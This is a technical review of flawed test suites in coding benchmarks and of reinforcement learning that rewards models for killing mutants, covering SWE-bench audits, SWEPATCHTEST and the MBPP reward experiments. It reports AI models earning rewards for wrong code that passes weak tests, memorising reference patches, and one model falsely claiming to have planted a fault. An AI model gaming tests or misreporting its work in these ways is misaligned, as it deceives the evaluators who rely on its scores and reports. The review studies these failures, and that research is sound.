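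A bigger concern is that Rajan's evidence that the patches are wrong is mainly the instruction to write wrong ones. His criterion for a successful attack doesn't require an input on which the patch misbehaves. He ran each patch in an isolated copy of the project's environment, using the benchmark's own test procedure, but this proves only that the tests accept the patch.

Models do not always follow such an instruction. In one example from Yu and colleagues, GPT-5 claimed to have planted a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib but had only left out a comment. Meta's mutant generator had the same problem. Some of Rajan's 14 tasks may therefore have accepted a harmless patch, but a stronger attacker or more attempts might have succeeded on more tasks, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

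### The 14-point gap and its narrow interval

Rajan then checked whether agents score better on the 14 tasks than on the other 35, as they should if the weak tests reward wrong patches. In the published results of 134 submissions, agents scored an average of 25.6 percentage points higher on the 14 tasks. This gap could also arise if those tasks were easier, so he compared tasks that human developers had rated as equally difficult. This reduced the gap to 14.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.8 to 16.5. The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions.

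The interval is much too narrow. Rajan combined the submissions as if each were an independent study, but all of them attempted the same 49 tasks. If the 14 tasks are easier in a way the ratings don't reflect, they are easier for every submission, and adding more submissions does not correct for that.

Combining 134 independent results of similar precision divides the margin of error by √134, or about 11.6. The published margin is 2.3 points, so the margin for a single submission must be roughly 27 points. If every submission solved the same tasks, combining them would not reduce that margin, and the interval would run from −13 to +41. Real submissions differ, so the correct margin lies between 2.3 and 27 points. Since agents tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, the interval could easily include zero.

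Rajan also reports that the gap varied no more between submissions than chance would predict, but shared tasks would produce the same agreement. The difficulty ratings accounted for almost half of the original gap, and a more precise measure of difficulty might account for more.

### Generated tests that reject the reference patch

Rajan also tried to repair the test suites for 11 tasks that scored poorly in his audit. Claude wrote tests to reject the wrong patches, and a language model read each test and predicted whether it would work. It predicted that the repair would succeed on 10 of the 11 tasks.

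Rajan then ran eight of the approved tests. Only one passed on the reference patch and failed on the wrong one, as intended. Six failed on the reference patch, and the test runner could not load the eighth. One of the six was for django-11276, the task about escape(). It required the function to turn codes into characters, the reverse of what escape() does.

He therefore added a step that runs each new test on the reference patch before the model judges it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (62%) failed. With this step, and with Claude allowed to retry after a failure, the process reported nine of the 11 tasks as repaired; without retries, it would have been three. These counts still depend on the model's prediction that a test would reject the wrong patch, since the process runs the tests only on the reference.

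A test that fails on the reference patch would probably reject every correct patch, so adding one to a reward suite could make the task impossible. Such tests are easy to find by running them on the reference patch. This check misses tests like the 42-character one, which the reference patch passes but other correct patches fail.

### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would no longer report scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because the tests reject correct solutions. Its engineers had reviewed the 138 tasks (27.6% of the benchmark) that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of these tasks.

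| Flaw | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests for features that the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

A task from the code checker pylint has the first kind of flaw. Its tests import get_annotation, a function the developers created in their fix. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses a different one fails before any test runs. A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the second kind. The developers fixed three issues in one change, and the tests check all three, but the model receives a description of only one.

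The 59.4% applies only to the sample. o3 is more likely to fail a task whose tests reject correct solutions, so the sample contains an unusually large share of such tasks. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the true share could be higher because the engineers did not review the other 362.

Rajan cites the 59.4% as one of four measurements consistent with his own. Both his figure and OpenAI's indicate that the benchmark is flawed, but Rajan counted tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch, while OpenAI's engineers mainly found tasks whose tests reject correct ones. Stricter tests would help with the first problem and could make the second worse.

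OpenAI's other reason was that models had been trained on the tasks. All the leading models it examined could reproduce the reference patch or details of the description for some tasks. A model that has memorized the reference patch can also pass an unfair test that rejects other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an edit_only parameter that the description did not specify, and the model wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it in version 4.1.

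OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited it in a similar way. The Decoder reports that OpenAI found roughly 30% of the tasks broken. In one task, the description specified a single space, but the hidden test required two.

Tests can accept wrong patches even when the task is hard for models, and SWE-bench Pro also has this problem. Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had passed, and rejected a previously accepted patch on 97 of them (65%).

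### Measuring both errors

*SWE-ABS* and *Probe to Generate* both present the number of rejected patches as their main result. That number rises when tests catch more wrong patches, but also when they reject more correct ones. A test that always fails would reject every patch, including the correct ones. Mutation testing normally excludes such a test because the tests must pass on the original program, but they can still reject other correct programs.

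Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the two errors separately in *SWEPATCHTEST*. They collected 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks, along with 82,579 patches by coding agents. Each task has an average of about 45 correct patches and 89 wrong ones. Twelve agents wrote test suites for each task, and the researchers ran them on the old code, the reference patch and all the other patches. In the table, a suite recognises the reference patch if it fails on the old code and passes on the reference patch. The last column counts only suites that also make no mistake on any other patch for the task.

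| Who wrote the tests | Reference patch recognised | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | No mistakes on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected the most wrong patches, but they also rejected or gave no clear verdict on half of the correct ones. Kimi K3's tests accepted the reference patch on only a third of the tasks and still rejected 80% of wrong patches, so the rejection rate means little by itself. The last column is strict, because one mistake among more than a hundred patches fails a task. The top three agents' scores in that column are too close to establish which is best.

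One test for the web server Caddy accepted a wrong patch and rejected a correct one, according to the benchmark's labels. The issue concerned a setting that lists several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, but this test did not, so it accepted a patch with the wrong order. It also required an error message when the list was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests call for, so it rejected a patch that the official tests accept. The reference patch still passed the test.

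These measurements depend on the official tests, because Lu and colleagues call a patch correct if it passes them. They used a language model and then a manual review to try to exclude tasks with weak or overly specific official tests. Any such tasks that remained would lead to some patches being mislabeled. In the Caddy example, the issue does not specify the order of the addresses, so the "wrong" patch may be acceptable.

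Lu and colleagues also used these measures to choose training examples for a smaller model that writes tests. One version was trained on examples chosen because their tests recognised the reference patch, and another on the same amount of data chosen by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. The second version rejected more wrong patches (64% against 59%) and accepted more correct ones (50% against 44%), so rejecting more wrong patches did not require rejecting more correct ones.

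Both rates matter when test results are used as a reward. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 40 are correct and 60 are wrong. One suite accepts all 40 correct patches and 12 wrong ones, a false acceptance rate of 20%. Of the 52 patches that receive a reward, 77% are correct. A stricter suite accepts six wrong patches, which halves the false acceptance rate, but it also accepts just 20 of the correct ones. The share of rewards that go to correct patches is still 77% (20 of 26), but half of the correct patches now receive no reward.

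A false rejection rate takes more work to measure than a mutation score. Researchers can't measure it with the reference patch, because they discard any new test that the patch fails. They need other correct patches, preferably from people or models that solved the issue in different ways, and they have to confirm that those patches are correct without relying on the tests being evaluated.

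## Test suites written by language models, and models trained to kill mutants

Language models now write many of the tests that other models have to pass. GPT-5 wrote the new tests in SWE-ABS, and GPT-4o wrote the input generators for HardTests. Most studies that compared coverage and mutation scores with real bugs used tests by human developers or older tools such as EvoSuite, so their findings may not apply to suites written by models. A model usually reads the code first and then writes a whole suite for one function at a time, whereas the studies from 2014 and 2018 drew random subsets from large pools of tests.

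Zhao, Zhou and Cohen repeated two of those studies with model-written tests in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* They used 318 Java methods from Defects4J, each with a real bug and a corrected version. Eleven language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote the tests. Two of the models ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning, giving 13 settings. In each setting, the model wrote one suite from the correct version of every method and another from the buggy version, for a total of 8,268 suites and 101,123 tests. A suite detects the bug if at least one of its tests passes on the correct version and fails on the buggy one.

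### Comparing models, and comparing one model's suites

The researchers used the suites written from correct code to test whether models whose suites score higher also detect more bugs. They averaged each setting's scores over all its suites and compared the 13 averages. They also used these suites to test whether the scores can distinguish a single model's stronger suites from its weaker ones. For this, they drew 100 of the model's suites at random, each for a different method, and calculated their average score and the share of bugs they detected. They repeated this 1,000 times.

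The table gives the correlations with bug detection between models. As before, the normalised mutation score counts only mutants in code that the suite executes. For the last three columns, the researchers cut every suite to the same number of tests.

| Score | Whole suites | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch coverage | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Statement coverage | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
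| Raw mutation score | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Normalised mutation score | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 |

Within a single model, the correlations were weak for every score, and for coverage they were typically below 0.2.

Suite size explained little. Models that wrote more tests detected somewhat more bugs, but the correlation was only about 0.4, and 13 data points are too few to distinguish that from zero. Most of the stronger correlations also remained when the number of tests was held constant. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model writes as many tests as a method seems to need, whereas a larger random subset of a pool scores higher because it contains more tests. This fits Chen and colleagues' objection that nobody builds a real suite by drawing tests at random.

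With 13 data points, the correlation of 0.86 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.96 by the usual formula. Even that interval assumes 13 independent models, but six companies made all of them and two models appear twice. The two values of 0.86 are also probably somewhat too high, because they are the highest of ten correlations the study calculated, using two ways of averaging. The interval for statement coverage is 0.10 to 0.87, so we can't conclude from these data that branch coverage is the better guide. Still, if there were no link, a correlation as strong as 0.86 would occur only about once in 6,000 tries. The link across models is probably real, but its strength is uncertain.

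It may also reflect general ability. A more capable model writes tests that run more code, kill more mutants and find more bugs, so another measure of ability might rank the models just as well.

The comparison within one model matters more to someone preparing tasks for training, who will often have a single model write all the suites and then want to know which tasks have weak ones. Each model wrote only one suite from the correct version of each method, so the random draws differed only in which methods they included. Averages over such draws correlate about as strongly as the individual values do. A correlation below 0.2 therefore means that knowing a model's tests cover one method more fully than another barely helps predict which method's bug they will miss. The correlation is weak partly because a suite either detects a bug or doesn't, which creates the ceiling that Chen and colleagues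 described. The experiment doesn't show how well the scores would compare two suites for the same method.

### When the model sees the bug

For suites written from the buggy code, the correlation between coverage and bug detection was weak in every comparison, including the one between models. One of the Defects4J bugs shows why. The method StringUtils.equals should return true if two pieces of text contain the same characters, even if Java stores them as different types. The buggy version uses Java's built-in string comparison, which returns false unless both are ordinary strings. The same model, given the same instructions, wrote these two checks:

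```
// written from the correct code
assertTrue(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));

// written from the buggy code
assertFalse(StringUtils.equals("abc", new StringBuilder("abc")));
```

The model wrote a test that requires the buggy behaviour, as if it were intended. Both checks run the method on the same input, so they have the same coverage, but only the first exposes the bug.

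Mutation testing doesn't help here either. It requires every test to pass on the starting program, so anyone running it on the buggy code would first have to remove the check that exposes the bug. The check that passes only because of the bug would stay and would raise the mutation score. For example, the assertFalse line kills a mutant that makes the buggy method always return true.

In a reward suite, this check would reject every correct program and accept programs with the same bug. Models don't always copy bugs this way. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research in which models shown buggy code still wrote some tests that exposed the bug, though far fewer than when shown correct code. Meta's test generator can also copy bugs into its tests, because it treats the current code as correct.

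A test can also take its expected value from the code under test each time it runs. In *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, Canedo (2026) studied such tests in an air traffic control simulator. One test checked the width of a holding pattern, the racetrack-shaped loop that a waiting aircraft flies. It calculated the expected width using the simulator's own function for the turning radius. One mutant lowered a speed from 230 to 200 knots, which shrank the pattern by 24%. The test allowed an error of only 6%, but it still passed because the expected width shrank too. After Canedo based the expected width on the published flight procedure, the test caught eight more of 46 mutants. This evidence comes from a single system, which Canedo built.

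Mutation testing can reveal the simulator's problem, because the mutants survive, but not the wrong expected answer in the assertFalse check. Because that answer is fixed, the check rejects later changes as reliably as one with the correct answer would. Finding the mistake requires a description of what the method should do, or a correct implementation to run the test on.

### Full coverage, unequal mutation scores

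Coverage is little help in ranking test suites that all cover nearly everything. In *Evaluating the effectiveness of class-level LLM-generated test suites in Python*, ten model settings, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote tests for 100 Python classes. With four prompts per setting, this produced 4,000 suites. Line and branch coverage were at or near 100% for every combination of model and prompt, but average mutation scores ranged from 90.2% to 96.2% across the ten settings.

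The human-written suites for the same collection averaged 88.3%. The study could score only suites that ran to the end, which the human suites did for 82 classes and the models' suites did for different sets of classes. The averages therefore don't show that the models wrote better tests.

The choice of model accounted for about 2% of the variation in mutation scores, and the choice of prompt for about 0.6%. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between classes, some of which are harder to test than others. A model's average score is therefore a poor guide to its weakest suites. The study did not use real bugs, so it can't show whether suites with higher scores would catch more of them.

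One prompt told the model to write tests that would fail if an operator, constant or condition changed. This prompt produced the highest mutation score in seven of the ten settings. Training a model can raise the score much further.

### Rewarding a model for killing mutants

Three systems from 2026 train models with rewards based on the mutants their tests kill. All three use the GRPO training algorithm and differ mainly in how they divide credit within a suite.

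In *MIST-RL*, the model writes one test at a time and earns points only for mutants that none of its earlier tests has killed. It loses points if a test fails on the reference solution, or if a test passes but kills no new mutant. This second penalty rises from about 0.55 for the first test to 1.36 for the tenth.

In one HumanEval problem, a function must determine whether rotating a list can sort it, and a mutant of the reference solution skips the first possible rotation. CodeRM-8B, the model the researchers started from, wrote tests with lists that were already sorted or that another rotation would sort, so the mutant passed. The trained model tested the list [2, 1], which only the skipped rotation can sort.

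On HumanEval's problems, training raised the share of mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0%, while the average suite shrank from 7.6 tests to 6.1. When the researchers also gave credit for mutants that earlier tests had already killed, the share was 65.1%. Without the penalty for redundant tests, the share stayed high but the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

Huang, Harman and colleagues (2026), in *Ockhamareto*, have the model write a whole suite at once. They score each suite like this:

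```
quality = 0.2 × share of tests that pass on the reference
        + 0.8 × share of mutants killed
```

The model writes eight suites for each function. A suite earns a bonus unless another of the eight is at least as good on both quality and number of tests, and better on one of them. Each test also gets its own credit, based on the mutants it was the first to kill. Suppose three tests kill 40, 2 and 0 new mutants out of 100. Their shares are 0.40, 0.02 and 0, which average 0.14. Subtracting the average from each share and halving gives credits of +0.13, −0.06 and −0.07. Training then makes the model more likely to write tests like the first and less likely to write tests like the other two.

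This calculation discourages the second test even though it caught two mutants that the first missed. Those two may be the hardest to catch, and a reward suite particularly needs tests for faults that ordinary tests miss.

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on about 10,500 Python functions and tested it on 2,126 others. Training raised the share of mutants killed by the first five tests of each suite from 14.5% to 49.9%. Their own version of MIST-RL, trained from the same model and data, reached 31.3%. Removing the credit for individual tests from their method lowered its 49.9% to 41.2%, and removing the bonus for short suites lowered it to 40.0%.

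Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, train a coding agent to fix software issues and to write a test for its own patch. For each attempt, the system creates wrong variants of the patch, some by fixed rules and some with the language model Claude Opus 4.8. It also uses wrong patches from the agent's other attempts at the same issue. The reward is:

```
reward = 3.0 × (1 if the patch is correct, otherwise 0)
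       + 1.0 × test score
       + up to 0.6 for how the agent worked

test score = share of the wrong patches that the test catches
           + 0.5 if it catches all of them
           − 0.5 if it accepts the agent's own patch and that patch is wrong
           − 0.25 if it rejects the agent's own patch and that patch is correct
```

The terms other than correctness can differ by at most 2.6 points in total, so a correct patch always scores higher than a wrong one, even if the wrong one comes with an excellent test.

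When successful attempts receive extra credit, the system divides it among the assertions in the test. If three assertions catch the same wrong patch, they share the credit for it, whereas an assertion gets the full credit if it is the only one to catch a patch.

The researchers trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on 230 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and evaluated it on the other 270. After learning from examples of earlier repair attempts, the model solved 35.2% of the tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct patches raised this to 39.6%. Adding the test score raised it to 40.7%, and adding credit for individual assertions raised it to 43.0%. When the researchers shuffled that credit at random among the assertions, the model solved 40.0%, so it seems to matter which assertions get the credit.

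### Ways to earn the reward without better tests

A score that describes suites well can become less reliable when a model trains to raise it. Coverage is the clearest case, and Huang and colleagues give it no weight in their reward. They point out that a model could raise coverage with assertions that something "is not None", which run the code but check almost nothing about the result. In the clamp example, such assertions would do no better than the bare calls, which reached 100% branch coverage and killed no mutants. Even though the reward left out coverage, branch coverage of the test functions rose from 20.5% to 62.7% during training, because a test has to reach a mutant before it can kill it.

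Crashes are another shortcut, because a mutant that crashes fails even a test without assertions. *MIST-RL* counts every failure on a mutant as a kill, whereas Mohsin and colleagues count a kill only if an assertion fails. When they also gave credit for crashes in one experiment, the share of tasks solved fell from 43.0% to 39.6%, and the share of accepted patches that were correct fell from 41.7% to 33.0%. The first drop is about nine of the 270 tasks and could be partly due to chance.

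The rule excluding crashes makes sense for training but would be misleading in measurement. When a suite serves as a reward, a program that crashes fails regardless of the suite's assertions, so leaving out crashes would make the suite's false acceptance rate look higher than it is.

A model might also write tests that fail on everything, which would kill every mutant. All three systems guard against this by running the tests on a correct program or penalising tests that reject one. Even so, after training, 31% of the small *Ockhamareto* model's tests failed on the reference solution, compared with 23% when it was trained without the credit for individual tests. Larger models trained in the same way killed more mutants, but more of their tests were wrong. The 27-billion-parameter model killed 61.0% of the mutants, and 40% of its tests failed on the reference solution.

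Running each test on the reference would catch tests that reject it, but not tests like the 42-character one from SWE-ABS, which accept the reference but reject other correct programs. *MIST-RL* and *Ockhamareto* don't report how often their tests do this.

Mohsin and colleagues report that their trained agent's tests accepted 78% of a set of correct patches other than its own. In another version, they took credit away from individual assertions that rejected correct patches. Acceptance of correct patches rose to 84%, and the tests also rejected slightly more of the wrong ones. Lu and colleagues also found improvement on both measures when they chose training examples by how often tests rejected correct code and accepted wrong code.

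### Whether the gains carry over to other faults

A model that scores higher on the kind of mutants used in its training may write better tests, or it may just have learned to catch those particular changes. For each system, results on other faults give some evidence about which explanation is right.

*MIST-RL* used tests to choose among ten solutions that another model had written for each HumanEval problem. The test-writing model produced suites for several of the candidates, and the system chose the candidate that passed the most suites. The choice was correct on 80 of the 164 problems with the trained model's tests and on 75 with CodeRM-8B's. With 20 solutions to choose from, the figures were 103 and 101. These gains are small compared with the rise in mutants killed from 45.5% to 74.0%.

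*MIST-RL* attributes the better choices to the higher mutation score, but its results include a counterexample. Qwen3-14B, a larger model without this training, killed 58.7% of the mutants, more than CodeRM-8B, yet its tests were less useful for picking correct solutions. Using them led to a correct choice on 73 problems with ten candidates and on 91 with 20.

*Ockhamareto* provides stronger evidence because it includes wrong programs that people submitted to programming contests, and its training data contained no contest programs. The table compares these submissions with mutants of ordinary library functions, the kind of fault used in training.

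| | Before training | MIST-RL | Ockhamareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library mutants rejected | 14.5% | 31.3% | 49.9% |
| Wrong contest programs rejected | 11.6% | 32.4% | 44.6% |
| Contest tests that pass on the reference | 13.8% | 64.1% | 61.5% |

Training on mutants helped the model catch these real mistakes. Some of the improvement came simply from writing valid tests, which the untrained model seldom did for contest problems. Validity doesn't explain the lead over MIST-RL, though, because MIST-RL's tests were valid slightly more often. The best suites still accepted 55% of the wrong programs. They averaged only three tests, so they would need many more before being used as a reward.

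In the most direct test of the question, Mohsin and colleagues collected wrong patches from four sources, each less like the training mutants than the one before, and measured how many the agent's tests rejected.

| Source of the wrong patches | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation rules used in training | 80% | 91% |
| Mutation rules left out of training | 73% | 84% |
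| Mutants from a generator left out of training | 68% | 79% |
| Wrong repairs by other systems | 62% | 74% |

The gain is 11 or 12 percentage points in every row, so the agent did not just learn to recognise particular mutation rules. But not all of the gain comes from mutants. On a separate set of patches, rewarding only correct patches produced about a third of the improvement in rejecting wrong ones.

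The level still falls steadily down the table. The tests accept 9% of mutants made by the familiar rules and 26% of wrong repairs by other systems. Estimating the false acceptance rate from the familiar mutants would therefore give about a third of the actual rate for those repairs.

The choice of mutants for training also mattered. Mohsin and colleagues compared several mutant generators by recording how often the agent's tests killed every mutant during training and how many newly generated mutants the tests killed afterwards.

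| Mutants used in training | Training tasks with every mutant killed | New mutants caught |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules only | 100% | 66% |
| With a weak model's mutants | 99% | 71% |
| With a related model's mutants | 95% | 78% |
| With a strong model's mutants | 88% | 85% |

The order in the last column is the reverse of that in the middle one. With mutants from fixed rules, the tests eventually reached a perfect mutation score on every training task because the mutants were so easy, and after that the agent could learn nothing more from them.

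A perfect score on new mutants is more informative but still leaves room for error. If a test kills all of M mutants drawn at random from some generator, the share of that generator's mutants that would survive is, with 95% confidence, at most:

```
1 − 0.05^(1/M)
```

The limit is 8.9% for 32 mutants and 4.6% for 64. It applies only to mutants from the same generator, and only if the test's author has not trained on the sampled mutants.

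The way the system labels patches also limits what the agent can learn. The system counts a patch as correct if it passes the task's official tests, but wrong patches often pass the official tests in SWE-bench Verified. The system leaves such variants out of its set of wrong patches, so the agent earns no credit for catching them. If the agent's own patch is wrong but passes the official tests, and the agent's test rejects it, the agent loses points for a false rejection. This training can therefore make the agent's tests agree more closely with the official ones without rewarding the agent for finding faults that the official tests miss.

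## Training the same model on a weak suite and on a stronger one

The share of rewards that goes to wrong code, which Xu and colleagues measured on TACO and CodeContests, depends on two numbers. Let c be the share of the model's programs that are correct, and a the suite's false acceptance rate. If the suite accepts every correct program, the share is:

```
wrong share of rewards = (1 − c)a / (c + (1 − c)a)
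```

If a test suite accepts 10% of wrong solutions, wrong code receives about 19% of the rewards when the model is right 30% of the time, and about 66% when it is right 5% of the time.

Both c and a tend to rise during training, because a better model is right more often but makes mistakes that are harder to catch. The two effects nearly cancelled in Liu and colleagues' HumanEval figures, where 19% of the accepted programs from CodeGen 16B were wrong, compared with 14% of those from GPT-4.

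The formula shows what a suite rewards, but not what the model learns from it. Measuring that requires training the same model separately on the weak suite and the stronger one, which Rajan named as the natural next step after his audit. He and colleagues had made such a comparison with contest problems, but with only one run per set of tests.

### One model, two rewards

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained small language models on 250 MBPP tasks with two rewards. One was for passing MBPP's original tests, about three per task, and the other was for passing the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. The tasks, random seeds, settings and amount of computing were the same for both. Before seeing the results, Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them.

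The extra tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them, and for 313 of the 378 tasks in MBPP+ the two sets share no tests. A program could therefore earn the second reward while failing an original test, and 1.25% of the programs that earned it did.

Zhang trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-Coder, deepseek-coder and Llama 3.2. Each model was trained five times on each suite, and each run used GRPO for 400 steps with groups of eight programs per task. Zhang then tested the trained models on 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval tasks, scoring them all with the extra tests regardless of which suite had supplied the reward.

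### Sixteen samples per task

Before training the models, Zhang used them to find the weak suites. A model wrote 16 programs for each task, and Zhang ran the original tests and the extra ones on them. A task's audit score is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the score is 0.4. The score estimates the quantity in the opening formula for a single task.

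A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones is only a suspected false acceptance, because the extra tests can be wrong. Zhang counted these programs during training and compared the counts with the audit scores.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | deepseek-coder | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit score and suspected share of rewards | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Suspected share of rewards, tasks flagged by the audit minus other tasks | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
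| Suspected false acceptances judged truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

For Qwen, 45.9% of the rewards on the 77 tasks that the audit had flagged came from suspected false acceptances, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The correlation fell only from 0.80 to 0.79 when Zhang adjusted for task difficulty.

Some of this agreement follows from the method. The audit and the later count apply the same two suites to programs from nearly the same model, since 400 training steps did not change it much. The correlation therefore shows that 16 samples give a fairly stable picture of a task, but not that the suspected programs are wrong.

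The audit also needs a stronger suite, and anyone who has one for every task could use it as the reward. Sampling is more useful when the stronger check takes a lot of work, such as having a person read the code, because it shows which tasks to check. About half of the suspected false acceptances came from 18 of the 250 tasks. The scores also carry over between models to some extent, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.75 between the three model families.

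An audit of sixteen sampled programs can still miss a weak suite. If only four of them pass the original tests and none of those four fails the extra tests, the true share of passing programs that would fail the extra tests could still be as high as 60%. Programs written during training revealed suspected false acceptances on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit. The audit has the least data on hard tasks, because few programs pass them, and wrong code can earn the largest share of the rewards on those same tasks.

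### What the rewards paid for

In the five Qwen runs on the original tests, the model wrote about 32,000 programs, and 59% of them passed. Of the programs that passed, 2,821 failed the extra tests, so about 15% of the rewards went to programs suspected of being wrong. Zhang classified all 2,821 under written rules and judged 1,342 (48%) to be wrong. By that count, about 7% of the rewards went to incorrect programs.

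Many of the others failed because of mistakes in the extra tests. One task is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The reference solution overwrites its running maximum instead of keeping the larger value, so the extra tests require 0 for "Aaa", although the right answer is 1. Of the 102 extra tests for that task, 48 require a wrong answer. Another task is to check whether brackets are balanced, and one of its tests uses an empty text, which the description doesn't cover.

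The second reward accepted less wrong code than the original tests but also rejected some correct code. If accurate tests help a model learn, this experiment may therefore have understated the benefit.

The 48% depends on the rules for judging programs. It fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48% as Zhang revised the rules to excuse more programs. In an earlier spot check, Zhang overturned six of 20 "truly wrong" labels. A few tasks supplied many of the programs, which makes the 95% confidence interval wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%. The higher figure for Llama comes from a less thorough audit.

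### Almost no difference on new tasks

The pass rate for Qwen's programs was 8.4 percentage points higher in the runs that used the original tests than in those that used the extra tests. This advantage disappeared on the held-out tasks, where the model trained on the extra tests scored 0.20 points higher, with an upper 95% confidence limit of 0.75 points. Zhang had decided in advance that a limit below 1.5 points would count as no meaningful loss from training on the original tests. The other two models also met this criterion on MBPP and HumanEval combined, but Llama's results on MBPP alone were too uncertain to meet it.

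This is less reassuring than it seems, because the models learned little from either suite. Qwen improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval. A loss of 0.75 points would be at least a third of the average improvement, and a loss of 1.5 points would be most of it.

Zhang also looked separately at the 47 held-out tasks with weak original suites. The models had never trained on these tasks, so a gap there would suggest they had picked up general habits from weak tests. For Qwen, training on the extra tests gave a lead of 1.6 points on these tasks and almost none on the other 81. But Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the gap. For deepseek-coder, the difference went the other way, by 1.4 points. These results don't establish that weak suites did more damage on such tasks.

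### Mistakes the models already made

Training does not appear to have taught Qwen to exploit the weak suites, since that should have increased the share of rewards given for suspected false acceptances. That share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for deepseek-coder.

The models already made the same mistakes before training. Zhang identified 11 wrong outputs that kept earning rewards, then drew new samples from the models as they were before training. Among suspected false acceptances, nine of the 11 outputs were at least as common before training as after. For the most frequent output, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the models were not repeating a single program.

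Zhang therefore describes the process as selection, in which the suite lets through errors that the model already makes and training does not invent new ones. The way GRPO assigns credit supports this explanation. Correct and wrong programs that pass in the same group get equal credit, so wrong programs get all the credit only when every passing program in the group is wrong. This happened in 12% to 14% of the groups in which any program passed, if suspected false acceptances are counted as wrong.

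Equal credit does not guarantee that the wrong share stays constant. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition for it to grow, assuming that the checker never rejects correct answers and that training follows the exact average reward:

```
(s_wrong − s_correct) · (s_correct − s_rejected)
    + q × |s_wrong − s_correct|² > 0
```

Here q is the fraction of accepted programs that are wrong. Each s is the direction in which a change to the model's parameters most increases the probability of one group of programs: wrong but accepted, correct, or rejected. The first term is positive if the changes that favour correct programs over rejected ones also favour wrong but accepted programs over correct ones. It could be negative if the model is learning to handle special cases that the wrong but accepted programs ignore. The second term is never negative and grows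 with q, so wrong programs that already receive a large share of the rewards tend to gain more.

This process had little time to work in Zhang's runs. The published counts imply that each step used 16 programs, eight for each of two tasks. At that rate, each of the 250 tasks came up about three times in 400 steps. A mistake specific to one task therefore had about three chances to earn a reward, more than a hundred steps apart.

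Zhang later trained deepseek-coder and Llama for 800 steps, with three runs per suite, and again found no growth. But each task still came up only about six times, and for Llama the test would have missed a four-point rise about 63% of the time. None of the runs shows what would happen with longer programs or with a larger model, which might detect weaknesses that these models could not.

### Why a fixed mistake is not noise

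Some theories of training with imperfect checkers predict that wrong answers will die out. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, summarise a checker with a single number, J, which is one minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. If p is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, their simplest version of GRPO changes it at this rate:

```
dp/dt = −η × (J / σ) × p²(1 − p)²
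```

The learning rate η and the standard deviation of the rewards σ are both positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong answers disappear if J is positive and take over if it is negative, and the model learns nothing if J is zero. Checker errors that leave J positive affect the speed of learning but not the final result. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker.

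In the Qwen runs, about 16,000 programs failed at least one of the two suites, and the original tests accepted 2,821 of them. If all 16,000 were wrong and the original tests rejected no correct programs, those tests had a false acceptance rate of about 18% and a J of 0.82. The theory would then predict that training on such a suite eventually removes wrong answers.

That prediction assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing, with the result random each time it is tested. A fixed test suite always gives the same program the same result, which changes the outcome even if the error rate is identical. For example, 5% of the model's programs for a task might be correct, and the suite might accept 10% of the wrong ones.

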